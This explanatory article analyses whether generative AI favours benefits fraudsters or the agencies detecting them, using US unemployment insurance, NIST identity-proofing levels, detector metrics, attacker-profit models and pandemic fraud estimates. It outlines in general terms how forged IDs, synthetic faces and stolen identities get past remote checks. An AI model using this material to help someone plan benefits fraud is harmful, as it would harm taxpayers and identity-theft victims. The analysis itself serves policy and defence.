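# The offense-defense balance between AI-enabled benefits fraud and AI fraud detection

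## How benefit claims are checked and how they are defrauded

Benefits fraud is obtaining a public payment by willfully misrepresenting who one is or what one is entitled to. Most agencies now take applications online from people no official ever meets. Criminals use generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request) to invent applicants, forge their documents and fake their faces. Agencies also use AI, much of it an older kind that scores claims for signs of fraud. The offense-defense balance is how the outcome of this contest depends on each side's spending and tools.

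Unemployment insurance is the main example here because auditors have studied it closely. It pays a weekly sum to people who have lost their jobs, for up to 26 weeks in most states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, the federal Department of Labor gives support and technical help, while the states decide who is eligible, pay the money and are responsible for preventing fraud. There are therefore 53 systems to attack or defend, counting the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Student aid and relief grants differ in the details, but the agencies that run them also have to establish who the applicant is and whether that person qualifies.

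### The form and the identity check

A claim starts with a web form that asks for details such as a name, an address, a Social Security number, the last employer and the reason the job ended. The state has to accept the form before it checks identity. Labor Department guidance sets that order so that anyone the state turns away gets a decision they can appeal, according to Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023). Michele Evermore, who was a senior official in the department's unemployment office until late 2022, told the outlet that states may verify identity but may not "have it be the front door that makes the decision". The rule protects honest claimants, but it also lets anyone, or any program that fills in forms, put a claim in the queue.

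The next step is identity proofing, in which an agency establishes that applicants are who they claim to be. The US standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this into resolution, validation and verification. In *Identity Verification*, testimony on behalf of GAO, Cruz Cain (2026) explained to Congress how the process works online, using the example of an applicant called John Smith.

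Resolution determines which person the applicant claims to be, since thousands of people may share a name like John Smith. The applicant types in his details and may photograph both sides of his driver's license, and the service compares them with records such as a state motor vehicle department's. Validation checks that nobody has altered the license, that its numbers follow the standard format, and that the information is current and belongs to a real person. Verification checks that the applicant is that person. He takes a selfie, which the service matches to the license photo, and enters a code that the service sends to his validated phone number.

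A name with no records behind it should fail at resolution or validation, and so should a doctored license. Verification is meant to stop a thief who has a real person's true details, but it can fail. Cruz Cain reported that the anti-fraud team at Login.gov, the federal government's shared sign-in service, had determined by May 2025 that fraudulent accounts had passed its proofing, and that the team expected attempts to grow much more sophisticated. She gave no count, so it is unclear how often people beat the checks.

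How demanding the three steps are depends on the identity assurance level, or IAL. An agency may also decide that a service needs no proofing at all. At IAL1, according to NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, the provider collects one piece of evidence, checks the applicant's core details against an authoritative or credible source, and confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant, for instance by having him return a code sent to an address on record. Matching faces is optional. IAL2 calls for two pieces of evidence, or one with a cryptographic signature that the provider can check. The provider can verify the applicant by automated face comparison, but also without biometrics, by having a trained employee compare the faces or by mailing a code to a confirmed postal address. IAL3 happens only on site, with a trained agent taking part in person or by video at a kiosk the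 provider controls, and the provider keeps a biometric sample. (Under the 2017 edition, IAL1 meant that nobody checked anything, and some recent documents still use it that way.)

Temoshok and colleagues also state what each level is for. IAL1 should limit attacks that scale easily, such as automated enrollment, and protect against synthetic identities, which criminals assemble from real and invented details. IAL2 adds protection against targeted attacks and "basic evidence falsification". Only IAL3, which requires people to appear in person, protects against advanced falsification. This division makes sense as long as few attackers have the skill or money to make a forgery that beats a remote check. Much of the argument about generative AI is over whether that is still true.

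Unemployment claims are checked at the middle level. The Department of Labor's *Announcement of Enhancements to Identity Verification Services and Funding Opportunity* (2026) lets states verify claimants online through Login.gov at IAL2, which matches a selfie to a photo ID, or in person at a post office after some online checks. States must also provide an option with no online step. If claimants enter their details directly into the federal system, the state must compare those details with its own records and investigate discrepancies where appropriate. When the department announced this in March 2026, 22 states were using the earlier version and 25 more could join.

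### Eligibility, scoring and payment

Passing the identity check does not establish that a claimant is entitled to benefits, a question Temoshok and colleagues exclude from their guideline. A claimant must have enough recent earnings and be able to work, available for work and actively looking for it. The state can check earnings against the wages employers report, but it depends far more on the claimant's word for the job search.

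The Georgia Department of Labor first checks a claimant's insured wages over the last 18 months, and examines why the job ended only if those wages are high enough. Once an examiner allows the claim, the money goes out within 24 to 48 hours. Massachusetts tells claimants in its guide *What to expect after you apply for unemployment insurance* that it will contact them and their employers to confirm details, that most reviews take three to four weeks, and that they should request benefits every week in the meantime. The Labor Department's standard is for states to make 87 percent of first payments within 21 days, and GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* compared selected states' performance with it. Any added check has to fit within those 21 days or it will delay some honest claimants' payments past them.

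While the claim waits, a detector scores it for signs of fraud. Some detectors are simple rules. GAO found that during the pandemic, states added a check for the same bank account or address on several claims. Others are models trained on past claims to recognize combinations of details associated with fraud. A third method, data matching, compares the claim with records held elsewhere. *Fraud and Improper Payments*, testimony by Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, describes a preliminary match between recipients of a health insurance tax credit and Social Security death records. It found more than 58,000 recipients recorded as dead, about 0.4 percent of the total for 2023. In 7,000 instances the recorded death came before the enrollment, which is hard to explain innocently unless the record is wrong. The others were alive when they enrolled, so their matches could reflect either fraud or a family's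 delay in reporting the death.

Staff therefore have to review the claims that the detector flags. For *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity*, Evermore and Parker (2026) surveyed state agencies in early 2026 and received valid responses from 34. Many of these agencies flag most suspected fraud before paying, but manual review is then the bottleneck. Better detection sends more claims to the same staff, and legitimate claimants wait. The finding about flagging before payment covers only suspected fraud, so it leaves out false claims that nobody suspects.

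### How to measure a detector

Suppose a state receives 100 claims, of which 10 are fraudulent, and a detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of fraudulent cases that the detector catches, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, here 8 of 17, or 47 percent. More than half the people this detector flags are therefore honest, even though it flags only one honest claimant in ten. If fewer than one claim in ten were fraudulent, the same detector would have lower precision.

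These numbers depend on where the agency sets the threshold. If it lowers the score at which it flags a claim, the detector might catch 9 of the 10 frauds but also flag 27 honest claimants. Recall would rise to 90 percent and the false positive rate to 30 percent, while precision would drop to 25 percent (9 of 36).

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a detector scores a random fraudulent claim above a random honest one. With 10 fraudulent and 90 honest claims there are 900 possible pairs, and if the fraudulent claim has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Researchers like the measure because it lets them compare detectors without choosing a threshold. An agency has to choose one, however, and a detector with a high AUC may still stop too many honest people at the threshold that catches enough fraud.

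Recall is the hardest of these numbers to learn in practice. Researchers running a laboratory test know which claims are fraudulent, but an agency knows only what its reviewers have confirmed. The two frauds in the "passed" column look like ordinary claims to the agency, and it may never discover them.

### Pay and chase, fraud and error

When the state discovers that a claim was false after paying it, it tries to recover the money, which auditors call "pay and chase". In *Combating Fraud*, Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress on behalf of GAO that investigation and prosecution address only a small fraction of fraud and return "pennies on the dollar".

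Whether a state can detect a fraud and recover the money depends on what the lie was about. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* separates eligibility fraud from identity fraud. In eligibility fraud, an identifiable person lies about entitlement, say by going back to work and hiding the wages. Identity proofing doesn't catch this, because the claimant is who he says he is. Wage records can reveal the lie, and the state knows whom to bill. In identity fraud, the person claims under an identity that is not his own, so the name on the file belongs to a victim or to no real person. The two can overlap, because an impostor also has to lie about a job, and some of the schemes states report use a fictitious employer to support the claim. In other cases, the claim is true and a thief takes over the account to redirect the payments.

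According to the Labor Department's account in a 2022 GAO report, wrong unemployment insurance payments historically came mainly from eligibility issues, such as unreported earnings, and identity theft became a main cause during the pandemic. States told Evermore and Parker that identity theft is still the type of fraud they see most often. Yet only a small part of what states overpaid went to the criminals who commit most of the fraud. States may now stop most impostors before paying them, or they may not have recognized some of those they paid.

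An improper payment is one that should not have been made or was made in the wrong amount, through fraud or error. Underpayments count, and so do payments made wrong by a clerk's typing mistake. Fraud requires willful misrepresentation, and Thomas notes that only a court or another adjudicating body can determine that it took place. Officials often blur the two in their statements. In a June 2026 letter to governors, the Department of Labor said New York was losing an estimated $2 million a day "to fraud and improper payments", a figure that does not show how much was stolen.

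GAO's *Improper Payments* puts federal improper payments at about $186 billion for fiscal year 2025, based on agencies' own estimates. That total includes $153 billion in overpayments, $10 billion in underpayments, $14.3 billion in payments with too little documentation to judge, and $8.4 billion in "technically improper" payments, where the right person got the right amount but the agency broke a rule in paying it. Unemployment insurance accounted for $5.6 billion of the total, or 14.9 percent of the program's spending. Bagdoyan repeated a separate GAO estimate that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, or 3 to 7 percent of its average obligations.

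Adding the two figures would count some money twice, because a payment won by fraud is also an improper payment. Comparing them is also unreliable. The fraud estimate covers the whole federal government and uses data from 2018 through 2022, which includes the peak of emergency pandemic spending. The $186 billion covers 64 programs in a single later year. It omits Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a welfare grant of about $16.5 billion, because the law does not let the responsible department collect the data. It can also miss fraud when a reviewer mistakes a well-made false claim for a proper payment. The fraud estimate is larger than the improper payment total, which would be impossible if both correctly measured the same payments. Neither figure measures benefits fraud specifically. For example, $57 billion of the improper payments come from Medicare, which pays hospitals, doctors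 and insurers.

### Where generative AI enters

Before filing a claim, an attacker can use generative AI to write phishing messages that collect personal details and passwords. AI can then generate consistent histories for many applicants to enter on the claim form. For identity proofing, it can produce an image of a license for the validation step and a photo or video of a face for verification. If the state writes to a fictitious employer, the attacker can use AI to write fluent answers. After approval, a cloned voice may help someone redirect a payment. Evermore and Parker include AI use among the tactics that states described, along with automated claim submission and attempts to bypass identity checks, but they do not report how many claims involve AI.

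Defenders can also use models at these stages to check documents for signs of manipulation and to summarize flagged files for reviewers, whose time is scarce. States told Evermore and Parker that they are exploring new technology to update their detection algorithms and cut false alerts. The federal Department of Health and Human Services has announced that it uses AI to police how states and other recipients audit their programs, the Winnipeg Free Press reported in *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). Agencies also still find a great deal with older methods. Thomas told Congress that the Small Business Administration screened its early pandemic loans with a rules-based tool, without AI, and identified $4.7 billion that had gone to ineligible recipients or unauthorized uses.

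## What it means for attackers or defenders to have the advantage

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war, where political scientists compared how easily one army could take territory with how easily another could hold it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define the term informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. They add that a balance exists only for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Benefits fraud therefore has several balances, because identity fraud and eligibility fraud face different checks.

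Researchers have since applied the idea to AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compares how much published research helps people who would misuse it with how much it helps people who defend against misuse. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares an AI system's capacity to harm society with its capacity to reduce such harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a shift toward defense makes harms less likely and less severe. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the edge in computer security and nine that defenders do, and concludes that the field is too varied for one answer. Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask how AI changes the current balance. That question also suits benefits fraud, because agencies never learn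 about some of the fraud they pay for and so cannot measure the starting balance exactly.

### How the balance depends on spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a function, S = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's investment, and S is the success the attacker can expect. For benefits fraud, S could be the dollars stolen in a year. They offer two ways to measure the balance. The first fixes a level of success and divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacker's investment that achieves it. Suppose a state spends $1 million a year on fraud checks, and criminals have to spend $200,000 to steal $5 million. The ratio is 5. If AI lets them steal the same amount for $100,000, the ratio rises to 10, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. The second fixes the ratio of the two investments and measures how much the attacker can expect to gain. Real figures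 for either measure are hard to find. Lohn cites earlier work in which cost estimates for offensive cyber operations varied by a factor of a million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main finding is that the balance can move when both sides invest more, even if the ratio between their investments stays the same. One of their examples is the search for unknown flaws in software. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender separately finds and fixes D of them. On average the attacker is left with A × (10 − D) / 10 usable flaws. That is 1.6 if each side finds 2, 2.5 if each finds 5, 1.6 again if each finds 8, and zero if each finds all 10. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

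They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. First, full defensive coverage of a point stops an attack there. Second, with enough investment the defender covers every point. Third, with less investment, some gap remains that the attacker can use. Fourth, an attack fails if it fails everywhere, but succeeds to some degree if it gets through anywhere. Missiles fired at a ship probably break the second condition. Each interceptor may miss, and too many interceptors would get in each other's way, so the number of hits keeps growing as both sides fire more.

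Garfinkel and Dafoe don't discuss benefits, but false claims resemble both of their cases in part. A loophole, such as a set of death records that an agency never consults, is like a software flaw, because the agency can close it for good. A stream of false claims is more like the missiles. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of the false claims it is applied to. If criminals file 100 false claims and the agency checks them all, 10 get through. If criminals file 1,000 and the agency checks them all, 100 get through, although the ratio of effort is the same. If the agency can still check only 100 and pays the other 900 unexamined, 910 get through. It could hold those 900 instead, but then honest claims in the same queue would wait too. Growth in effort on both sides comes to favor the defender only if the agency has a check that stops nearly every false claim and can run it on all of them.

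One side may have the advantage in the short run and the other in the long run. For software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, partly because automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the long run, they expect defenders to win if the tools can find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect attackers to gain first. An attacker who fails can easily try again, whereas a defender's error either lets someone in or disrupts honest users, and defenders need time to test and install whatever they build. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, report a similar forecast from workshops with 43 experts on online harms, including scams. In that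 forecast, attacks outpace existing defenses at first, and AI then makes better defenses possible.

All of these are predictions, and the optimistic part of each depends on defenders using the time they have. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the scaling result matters in practice only if defenders invest. For a benefits agency, the short run lasts as long as it takes to buy a system, change a rule or staff a counter, which could be years.

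### Separating AI's effect from the fraud that existed anyway

The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, has analyzed how AI may affect unemployment insurance fraud. It writes that international crime rings committed most of this fraud during the pandemic, using hacked personal data and networks of automated accounts. Maryland alone had half a million fraud attempts in May and June 2021. The gangs did this without ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

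A large amount of fraud today is weak evidence about AI's effect. Guo and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond what traditional methods could do. Suppose criminals file 1,000 false claims a year by hand, then switch to AI and file 1,100. A survey would find AI in every false claim, but if the criminals would otherwise have kept filing 1,000, AI has added only 100. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) gives some reason to take this distinction seriously. It covers an underground fraud forum where a small group of users, those who link the different stages of a fraud, produce most of the useful material. Generative AI has so far spread through these same users and has not reorganized the trade. But this is evidence about who uses the tools on one forum, and criminals can file more claims even if the trade's structure stays the same.

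Comparing fraud across years can also mislead. Emergency programs paid more money to more people under looser checks, so fraud would have fallen when they ended even if agencies had not improved. AI has shifted the balance toward attackers if the agency ends up worse off than it would have been running the same program with neither side using the new tools. Defining "worse off" takes two formulas, one for each side.

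### What a false claim is worth to the attacker

The expected profit on a fraudulent claim is pB − c, where p is the chance that the agency pays, B is the payout, and c is the cost of preparing and filing the claim. A fraudulent claim is therefore worth filing only if p is greater than c/B. Guo and colleagues use the same form for cyberattacks.

| Case | B | p | c | Expected profit per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
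| Large benefit, claim prepared by hand | $10,000 | 2% | $50 | $150 |
| AI cuts the cost | $10,000 | 2% | $5 | $195 |
| AI cuts the cost, better checks halve p | $10,000 | 1% | $5 | $95 |
| Small benefit, claim prepared by hand | $300 | 2% | $50 | −$44 |
| Small benefit, AI cuts the cost | $300 | 2% | $5 | $1 |

For the large benefit, a tenfold cut in cost adds only $45 to the profit because the cost was already small. Halving the chance of payment reduces the profit by $100. By this measure, a modest improvement in checking matters more than a much larger improvement in the criminals' tools.

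Profit per claim can mislead, however, because a criminal can file more claims when each one costs less. With $500 to spend, he can file 10 claims at $50 each and expect $1,500 in profit. At $5 each he can file 100 claims and expect $9,500, even if p is halved to 1 percent. To keep his expected profit at $1,500, the agency would have to cut p from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. This assumes that he has 100 identities to use and that the hundredth claim is as likely to succeed as the first. Defenders dispute the second assumption.

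The small benefit goes from a loss to a gain of one dollar, which changes which benefit programs criminals will target. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make the same argument about software. Criminals have mostly attacked software with millions of users because developing an attack costs too much to recoup from a few thousand, and large language models lower that cost. They also observe that AI's mistakes matter little to an attacker. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses 10 percent of the value. An agency whose detector made mistakes at that rate would face serious complaints from honest claimants.

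How far c falls depends on what it consists of. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) has a similar model for deceptive emails, in which the main costs are the criminal's time, valued at a wage, and a fixed cost for computing. AI reduces the time needed. A benefits thief may also have to buy stolen personal details and find a bank account that can receive the money without exposing him, and a chatbot does little to make those cheaper. If they make up $40 of the $50, a tenfold cut in the rest lowers c only to $41, and the $300 benefit stays unprofitable.

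### What fraud costs the agency

The defender's total cost is unrecovered losses, plus the cost of controls, plus the harm to honest people wrongly blocked. Guo and colleagues count the first two and assume for simplicity that the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. An analysis of benefits fraud needs the third term because an agency could bring its losses to zero by paying nobody.

The two formulas can give conflicting answers. In another hypothetical example, a state receives 99,000 honest claims and 1,000 false ones, each for $10,000. At p = 2 percent, it pays 20 false claims and loses $200,000 if it recovers nothing. A new control costs $50,000 and halves p, which saves $100,000. But it also wrongly blocks 0.2 percent of the honest claimants, or 198 people, and the delay does each of them $500 worth of harm. That adds $99,000, so the state's total cost rises by $49,000 even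 though the criminals earn less. The $500 figure is debatable for a household that misses its rent, and a higher one would make the control look worse.

An advantage for defenders has to mean that the total cost falls. Lower profits for attackers aren't enough if the agency achieves them by turning away people who are entitled to benefits.

### The argument that attackers gain

The case for the attackers has four premises.

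1. Generative AI makes convincing false claims cheaper to produce, in almost any number.
2. The forged documents and faces pass the checks that agencies rely on.
3. Detectors lose accuracy faster than agencies renew them.
4. Agencies have no stronger check to fall back on.

If all four are true, c falls, p does not fall enough to make up for it, and the agency's total cost rises.

The Niskanen Center argues for the first premise in the case of unemployment insurance. It sorts the fraud into three kinds. AI should make little difference to workers who fail to report a new job, since they only have to keep quiet. It could help criminals file new claims under stolen identities, and help them invent a company, "lay off" its imaginary staff and claim benefits for them. The center expects AI to have the largest effect by automating these ordinary schemes, and a smaller one through more elaborate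 tricks such as a fake person on a video call. It compares this with hiring, where applicants now use AI to send out tailored résumés in seconds and employers have turned to AI to sort them.

This version of the argument does not need the second premise. The center argues that even if a clerk could easily spot most false claims, a large enough number would overwhelm an unprepared office, as happened in the pandemic, and legitimate claimants would wait longer. The harm would then include these delays as well as the stolen money.

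Refund fraud offers evidence for the second premise. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) draws on interviews with online merchants and platform workers about customers who use AI to fake evidence for refunds. Merchants check the evidence with general AI tools and their own rules of thumb, but both are becoming less effective as the fakes improve. Faking evidence costs the customer almost nothing, while the merchant has to show that it is false. The comparison with benefits fraud is partly fair, because an agency that denies a claim must give a decision that the claimant can appeal. However, a state can look up a claimant's wages, and merchants have no comparable records to check.

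The third premise, about speed, can only be settled by measuring how quickly detectors lose accuracy. Guo and colleagues offer some general support for it. They found that most proposed defenses against deepfakes address older kinds of attack, and they expect attackers to respond to each better defense with countermeasures built on the same AI.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. Guo and colleagues come closest to concluding that attackers have the advantage, but they limit that conclusion to the short term and to computer security. The Niskanen Center rejects the premise as a claim about what agencies could do, though it accepts something like it as a description of what they were doing. It notes that a 1998 law ended in-person unemployment offices and moved claims to the telephone and the internet.

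### The argument that defenders gain

The defenders' case also has four premises.

1. People who file false claims in bulk leave traces that the claims share, such as a bank account or an address.
2. Agencies see many claims together, while attackers see only their own results.
3. Some checks do not depend on whether an image looks realistic.
4. Agencies can apply those checks before they pay.

Together they imply that p falls as a criminal files more claims, which the $500 example left out. At B = $10,000 and c = $5, an agency has to get p below 0.05 percent, or one claim in 2,000, to make filing unprofitable. An agency that judges each claim alone seems very unlikely to manage that, but if 100 claims send their money to the same account, discovering one can stop all of them.

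Much of the reasoning behind the first two premises comes from Lohn, who was writing about computer networks. Defenders can watch everything that happens on their own systems and share what they find. Making more attempts gives an attacker a better chance of success but also makes detection more likely, and defenders can use a discovery to trace the source and disrupt the next attack. Lohn also points out that a failed attempt does an attacker little harm unless it reveals his methods. In benefits fraud, it matters whether AI can vary the traces a failed claim leaves. A program can write a different work history for every claim, but it can't as easily open a different bank account for each one.

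The second premise is true only of agencies that pool their data, and unemployment insurance has 53 separate systems. The Niskanen Center considers this a serious obstacle, because states' rules are often incompatible and most states would struggle to build their own AI system. It discusses a full federal takeover, which states and many in Congress would resist, and a compromise in which the federal government builds shared software and each state sets its own benefit levels. Attackers can also learn from each other, on forums like the one in *All the Pieces Matter!*, although that study suggests they are vulnerable because they depend so much on the few people who connect the stages.

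The Niskanen Center argues most clearly for the third and fourth premises. It proposes that claimants verify their identity in person, at a job center or post office, with video in remote areas and exceptions for people with disabilities. It concedes that criminals could still cheat such a system, but says they could no longer do so at scale. A visit raises c for every claim, and AI can't lower it again because somebody has to turn up. The center also expects the visits to help people find work, and cites an existing program of mandatory in-person appointments that shortened claimants' time on benefits by three weeks. Wage records are another check that doesn't rely on images, but they won't expose a thief who claims in the name of someone who really earned the wages.

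The center also considers using AI to fight AI-enabled fraud, and the people it consulted see the risks differently. Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, says the tax authorities already automatically compare claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, with wage forms. He also warns that Michigan's attempt to automate its review of unemployment claims led to a "massive increase in denials", but hopes that more general models, which understand context better, will make fewer such errors. Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America*, a book on government technology, responds to such worries that the present system is hardly worth protecting, because one in six eligibility decisions for food aid is substantively wrong, and 44 percent are wrong if procedural errors count. The center concludes that low-tech checks will be easier to introduce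 soon and more likely to keep working as AI advances.

Much of both arguments could be true at once, since claims can get cheaper to file and forgeries can improve while mass filing still leaves traces. The direct conflict is between the attackers' fourth premise and the defenders' third and fourth. If agencies can apply a check that doesn't depend on images, to everyone and in time, it matters much less that fake faces look real or that detectors become outdated. If they can't, defenders have to rely on finding patterns across claims. The answer may also vary with the size of the benefit. If an in-person check costs an agency $20 per person, that is 0.2% of a $10,000 payout but about 7% of a $300 grant, not counting claimants' travel costs.

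## Identity fraud against pandemic relief programs

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best baseline for judging AI's effect on benefits fraud, because criminals stole benefits on an enormous scale before they had generative AI. Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), the unemployment program they abused most, in March 2020, and it expired in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GAO's main fraud estimate runs to May 2023, but states had paid out nearly all of the money before ChatGPT came out. GAO counted about $878 billion in unemployment spending from April 2020 through September 2022, and The Washington Times (2023) put the total for the full period of the fraud estimate at roughly $900 billion.

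Thieves also targeted two loan programs at the Small Business Administration (SBA). The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) lent through private lenders so that businesses could keep paying their staff. The COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan program (EIDL) lent directly to businesses hurt by the pandemic. By the end of 2024, courts had found 2,532 defendants guilty of pandemic relief fraud, and almost 95 percent of them had defrauded unemployment insurance or one of these loan programs, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025).

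### What opened the door

PUA covered people whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out, such as the self-employed and gig workers. In its first nine months, applicants certified their own work history and eligibility, and states approved and paid claims without the ordinary program's review, according to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*. Many applicants had no employer for the state to check with. The average benefit was $232 a week in the 40 states GAO analyzed, and the federal government added $600 a week to every unemployment payment through July 2020, so an average false claim was worth $832 a week during that period.

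In December 2020 Congress began requiring documents proving past work and told states to verify identity where practicable, but much of the damage had happened by then. A 2021 ProPublica investigation reported that California traced 95 percent of its confirmed fraudulent payments to Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) claims, and that Pennsylvania estimated nearly 84 percent of its PUA claims were false.

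Officials disagree about who removed the fraud controls. Brent Parton, then a senior Labor Department official, blamed long neglect of state computer systems and Congress's direction to drop key controls. Bagdoyan, who directs GAO's forensic audits, said in Federal News Network's *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling* that states mostly relaxed the controls on their own because they were overwhelmed with applications. Both accounts may be partly right. The law allowed PUA applicants to certify their own eligibility, but it did not stop states from comparing claims with death records or claims in other states, and many states failed to do so.

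Most states had begun paying PUA claims by the end of May 2020, and many added fraud controls only later. In spring 2023, GAO asked state agencies which controls they had used and when, and 47 states and the District of Columbia replied.

| Control | In use by April 2020 | By June 2020 | In the peak month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a government-issued ID | 35% | 58% | 85% |
| Identity verification by an outside company | 19% | 29% | 79% |
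| Multistate data hub | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| Social Security number check | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Internet address check | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Data analytics | 44% | 58% | 92% |

These answers probably overstate the states' controls, because GAO did not verify the answers and a state could report a control that it applied to only some claims. A common mistake was to run new checks only on new applications, so a thief whose claim the state had approved in April could keep collecting even after the state added an effective check in July.

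Old computers made matching even harder. Federal funding for running state unemployment systems was at a 30-year low when the pandemic began, ProPublica reported, and one state was running its program on a mainframe from the 1970s. North Dakota recruited programmers from Latvia because few people elsewhere still knew its software. As claims surged, databases froze or became very slow. The Labor Department's inspector general found that 20 states had not performed all the database checks that federal rules required, and 44 had not performed all the recommended ones.

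States therefore approved claims that would have looked absurd if compared with one another. One Social Security number was used to file in 40 states, and 29 of them paid a total of $222,532. In the sample of payments that GAO later examined, one email address was linked to more than 2,000 other payments. The multistate data hub is meant to catch such claims. In April 2020, fewer than half of the states that answered GAO's survey were using it. By September 2023, all 53 systems were, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

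A thief with a victim's real name, birth date and Social Security number can still pass any check that only tests whether those details belong together. John Pallasch, an assistant secretary of labor in the first Trump administration, called the confusion between validating data and verifying a person "the inherent flaw in all of this". Hackers broke into company and government databases 2,229 times between 2010 and 2019 and exposed nearly 6.9 billion records, by one count that ProPublica cites.

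Stolen personal details were cheap. One seller on a dark web market asked $70 for an identity profile tailored to a particular state. In his testimony to Congress, *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Support American Workers and Businesses* (2024), JT Taylor, head of fraud at the identity verification company ID.me, described a newspaper interview with a student in Africa. The student said he paid about $2 for each stolen identity and that roughly one claim in six succeeded. If a successful claim paid $832 a week for ten weeks, the expected profit per claim, pB − c, would be about $1,385 with a $2 identity and $1,317 with a $70 one. This estimate relies on one criminal's own account and leaves out his time and the cost of moving the money. Still, each claim cost so little compared with the payout that a tool for making claims cheaper would have added little to the profit on each.

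### How much criminals took from unemployment insurance

Undetected fraud can't be counted directly, so every large estimate is extrapolated from a smaller set of data. GAO's early estimate, published in December 2022, was over $60 billion. From samples of ordinary unemployment claims, the Labor Department had estimated about $8.5 billion of fraud in the ordinary program from July 2020 to June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Fraud*. GAO applied the lower bound of the department's fraud rate to spending across all the unemployment programs, and called the uncertainty in the result very high. The method assumed that PUA, where applicants vouched for themselves, had no higher a fraud rate than a program in which states check wages.

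That assumption was wrong, because GAO later found higher fraud rates in PUA than in the other programs. In September 2023 GAO replaced the figure with a range of $100 billion to $135 billion for April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits states paid. This time it drew its own sample of payments, compared them with other federal databases, and had staff review them by hand. It also built a statistical model of claims and economic conditions, and used imputation, which fills in what investigators can't observe from the cases they can. The range reflects the sample's 95 percent confidence interval and checks against several data sources.

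The Labor Department told GAO that the range was probably too high. Parton objected that GAO had relied too much on a small sample and had measured "fraud risk" rather than fraud. GAO replied that several levels of reviewers had examined the sampled cases, and that it had counted a payment as fraudulent only if several indicators were present or the recipient was dead. Bagdoyan thinks the range is too low, because GAO did not have a full picture of fraudulent cases to sample from.

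The department's objection has some force, because GAO's reviewers relied on indicators rather than court findings. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for payments the reviewers misclassified. However, their rule probably missed some fraud too. An impostor who used a living victim's correct details, one bank account and one address might show no second indicator. The department also had a reason to prefer a lower number, since it oversees the program. GAO's range remains the best estimate available, although the true figure could be above or below it.

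PUA's share is less certain. The Labor Department estimated in 2023 that 35.9 percent of PUA spending was improper. Overpayments made up 17.0 percent and underpayments 1.5 percent, and for the other 17.4 percent reviewers could not tell whether the payment was valid. The department refused to call any of this a fraud estimate. RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023), an opinion piece, estimates PUA fraud from the inspector general's older projection of $76 billion, which assumed that 8.57 percent of spending went to fraud. It assumes that GAO's range is higher only because GAO better captured PUA fraud. If PUA claimants received about $330 billion, including the weekly supplements, then $51 billion to $86 billion of that, or 15 to 26 percent, went to fraud. This is a reasonable guess, but GAO's sampling may also have raised the estimate for the other programs.

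### The $400 billion claim

In June 2021 Blake Hall, the chief executive of ID.me, said that the United States had lost more than $400 billion to false unemployment claims, perhaps half of all the money paid. ID.me was then selling identity verification to more than two dozen states. Hall told ProPublica that he had based the figure on how sharply claims fell after states adopted his service. In New York, new Pandemic Unemployment Assistance claims fell by 89 percent. In five states, he said, more than half of the people who had already filed did not try to confirm their identity when the state asked.

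Neither the fall in new claims nor the count of suspicious claims measures the dollars lost to fraud. Some of the people who stopped applying may have been honest applicants who could not get through identity verification. ID.me's own data showed average waits of more than four hours for its video interviews in 14 of 21 states in April 2021. Some people who ignored the request to verify their identity may have gone back to work and no longer needed the benefit. A state loses no benefits on a false claim it rejects, so a count of suspicious claims overstates the losses.

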